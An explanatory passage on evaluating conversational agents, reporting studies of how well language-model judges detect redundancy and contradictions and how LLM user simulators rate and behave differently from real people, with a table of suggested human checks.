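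ChatGPT's written reasoning shows where it went wrong. In one conversation, the user mentions having a younger brother, and the chatbot later asks, "Are you older than your brother?" ChatGPT judged the question not repetitive because nobody had answered it. In other cases it mixed up the speakers or applied the definition too broadly. Finch and colleagues suggest comparing the message with each earlier turn separately, as the specialised contradiction detector in the table was designed to do.

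The ChatGPT version in this study dates from March 2023, so its error rates can't be used to estimate a current judge's. Newer evidence is more encouraging but incomplete. For instance, Zhu and colleagues' repeated judging of medical consultations measures a judge's consistency, but a consistent judge can still repeat the same errors.

Price is still a strong argument for using a model. Labelling one fault in one conversation cost about $0.02 with ChatGPT and between $0.29 and $1.96 with people.

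### Simulated users as raters

Some developers also have the simulated user fill in the satisfaction survey. Because a simulated user has no real need for the agent to meet, this may not solve the problem that only a participant knows how a conversation felt.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 user simulators with 451 people playing customers in the same 165 airline and shopping tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Afterwards, the people answered survey questions such as "Does the agent feel human-like?" The researchers also had models answer the survey and examined GPT-5.1's ratings most closely.

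GPT-5.1 rated the agent's human-likeness an average of 1.11 steps higher than people did on a three-point scale (no, partially, yes), a gap of more than half the scale's length. Its ratings of willingness to use the agent again were 0.83 steps higher on a five-point scale, and its overall score was too high by 18% of the scale. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so subtracting the same amount from every score wouldn't correct its ratings.

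The simulators were also easier for the agent to help. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, one person replied only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote full sentences and explained that it couldn't remember the order number. GPT-4o finished in three turns and the person in eight. About 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained a polite word such as "please", compared with 15% of people's. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

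The participants were role-playing too, so a customer with a real refund at stake might be even less patient. Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-5 to remove participants who had done the task badly. In a test, this filter rejected 6 of the 40 conversations that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to remove awkward but genuine participants, the true gap between people and simulators is larger than the published one.

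Newer models have not obviously fixed this. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, showed models 735 real conversations, one turn at a time, and asked when the user would give up. GPT-5.4 picked the right turn in 3.9% of the conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. A simulated user that stays until the agent succeeds will rate the agent higher than a person who left in annoyance.

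Changing the simulator can reverse the ranking of two agents. In *UserSimCRS v2*, Bernard and Balog (2025) generated 100 conversations between each of several simulated users and five film recommenders, then scored them automatically. One simulator followed a list of things to say, and two relied entirely on a language model. In one set of tests, the recommender IAI MovieBot had the lowest user satisfaction score (1.5 out of 5) when paired with the list-based simulator and the highest (2.5) when paired with one of the others.

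MovieBot could have deserved both scores, because the simulators may have produced very different conversations. It may handle a user who states one preference at a time much better or worse than one who chats. Bernard and Balog collected no human ratings in this case study, so we don't know which ranking real users would support. Their fluency scores also conflate fluency with naturalness, because they define fluency for the judge as how natural a reply seems compared with a human one.

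### What to give a model judge, and what to check

| Criterion | Reasonable use of a model judge | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | Finding messages with obvious language errors | Read the low-scoring messages, and make sure that factual errors don't lower the score |
| Naturalness | Separating very good agents from very bad ones | Have people compare conversations, especially when judging simulated users |
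| Consistency | Listing possible contradictions, with both messages | Confirm each one, and read a sample of messages the judge passed |
| Redundancy | Listing repeated questions and information | Decide whether the repetition was useful, and read a sample of passed messages |
| Feedback-following | Answering a specific question about each request | Check the questions, and some of the answers |
| Satisfaction and willingness to return | Trying out a survey before people see it | Ask real participants |

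Fluency is the safest of these criteria to give a model judge, as long as the developer wants to find broken messages rather than rank two agents that both write well. The best evidence on feedback-following comes from *MultiChallenge*, where model judges agreed well with people only when they had a specific question to answer, so the person who writes the questions does much of the judging.

Checking only the messages that the judge flagged for inconsistency or redundancy would never reveal the ones it missed. If someone reads 300 randomly chosen messages that the judge passed and finds no contradictions, the share of passed messages with contradictions is very probably below 1%, by the statistical rule of dividing 3 by the sample size. Among 10,000 passed messages, nearly 100 could still contain contradictions.

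Developers should repeat these checks whenever they change the judge or its prompt. They should also repeat them when the agent improves, because its remaining faults are likely to be subtler than those the judge is known to detect.
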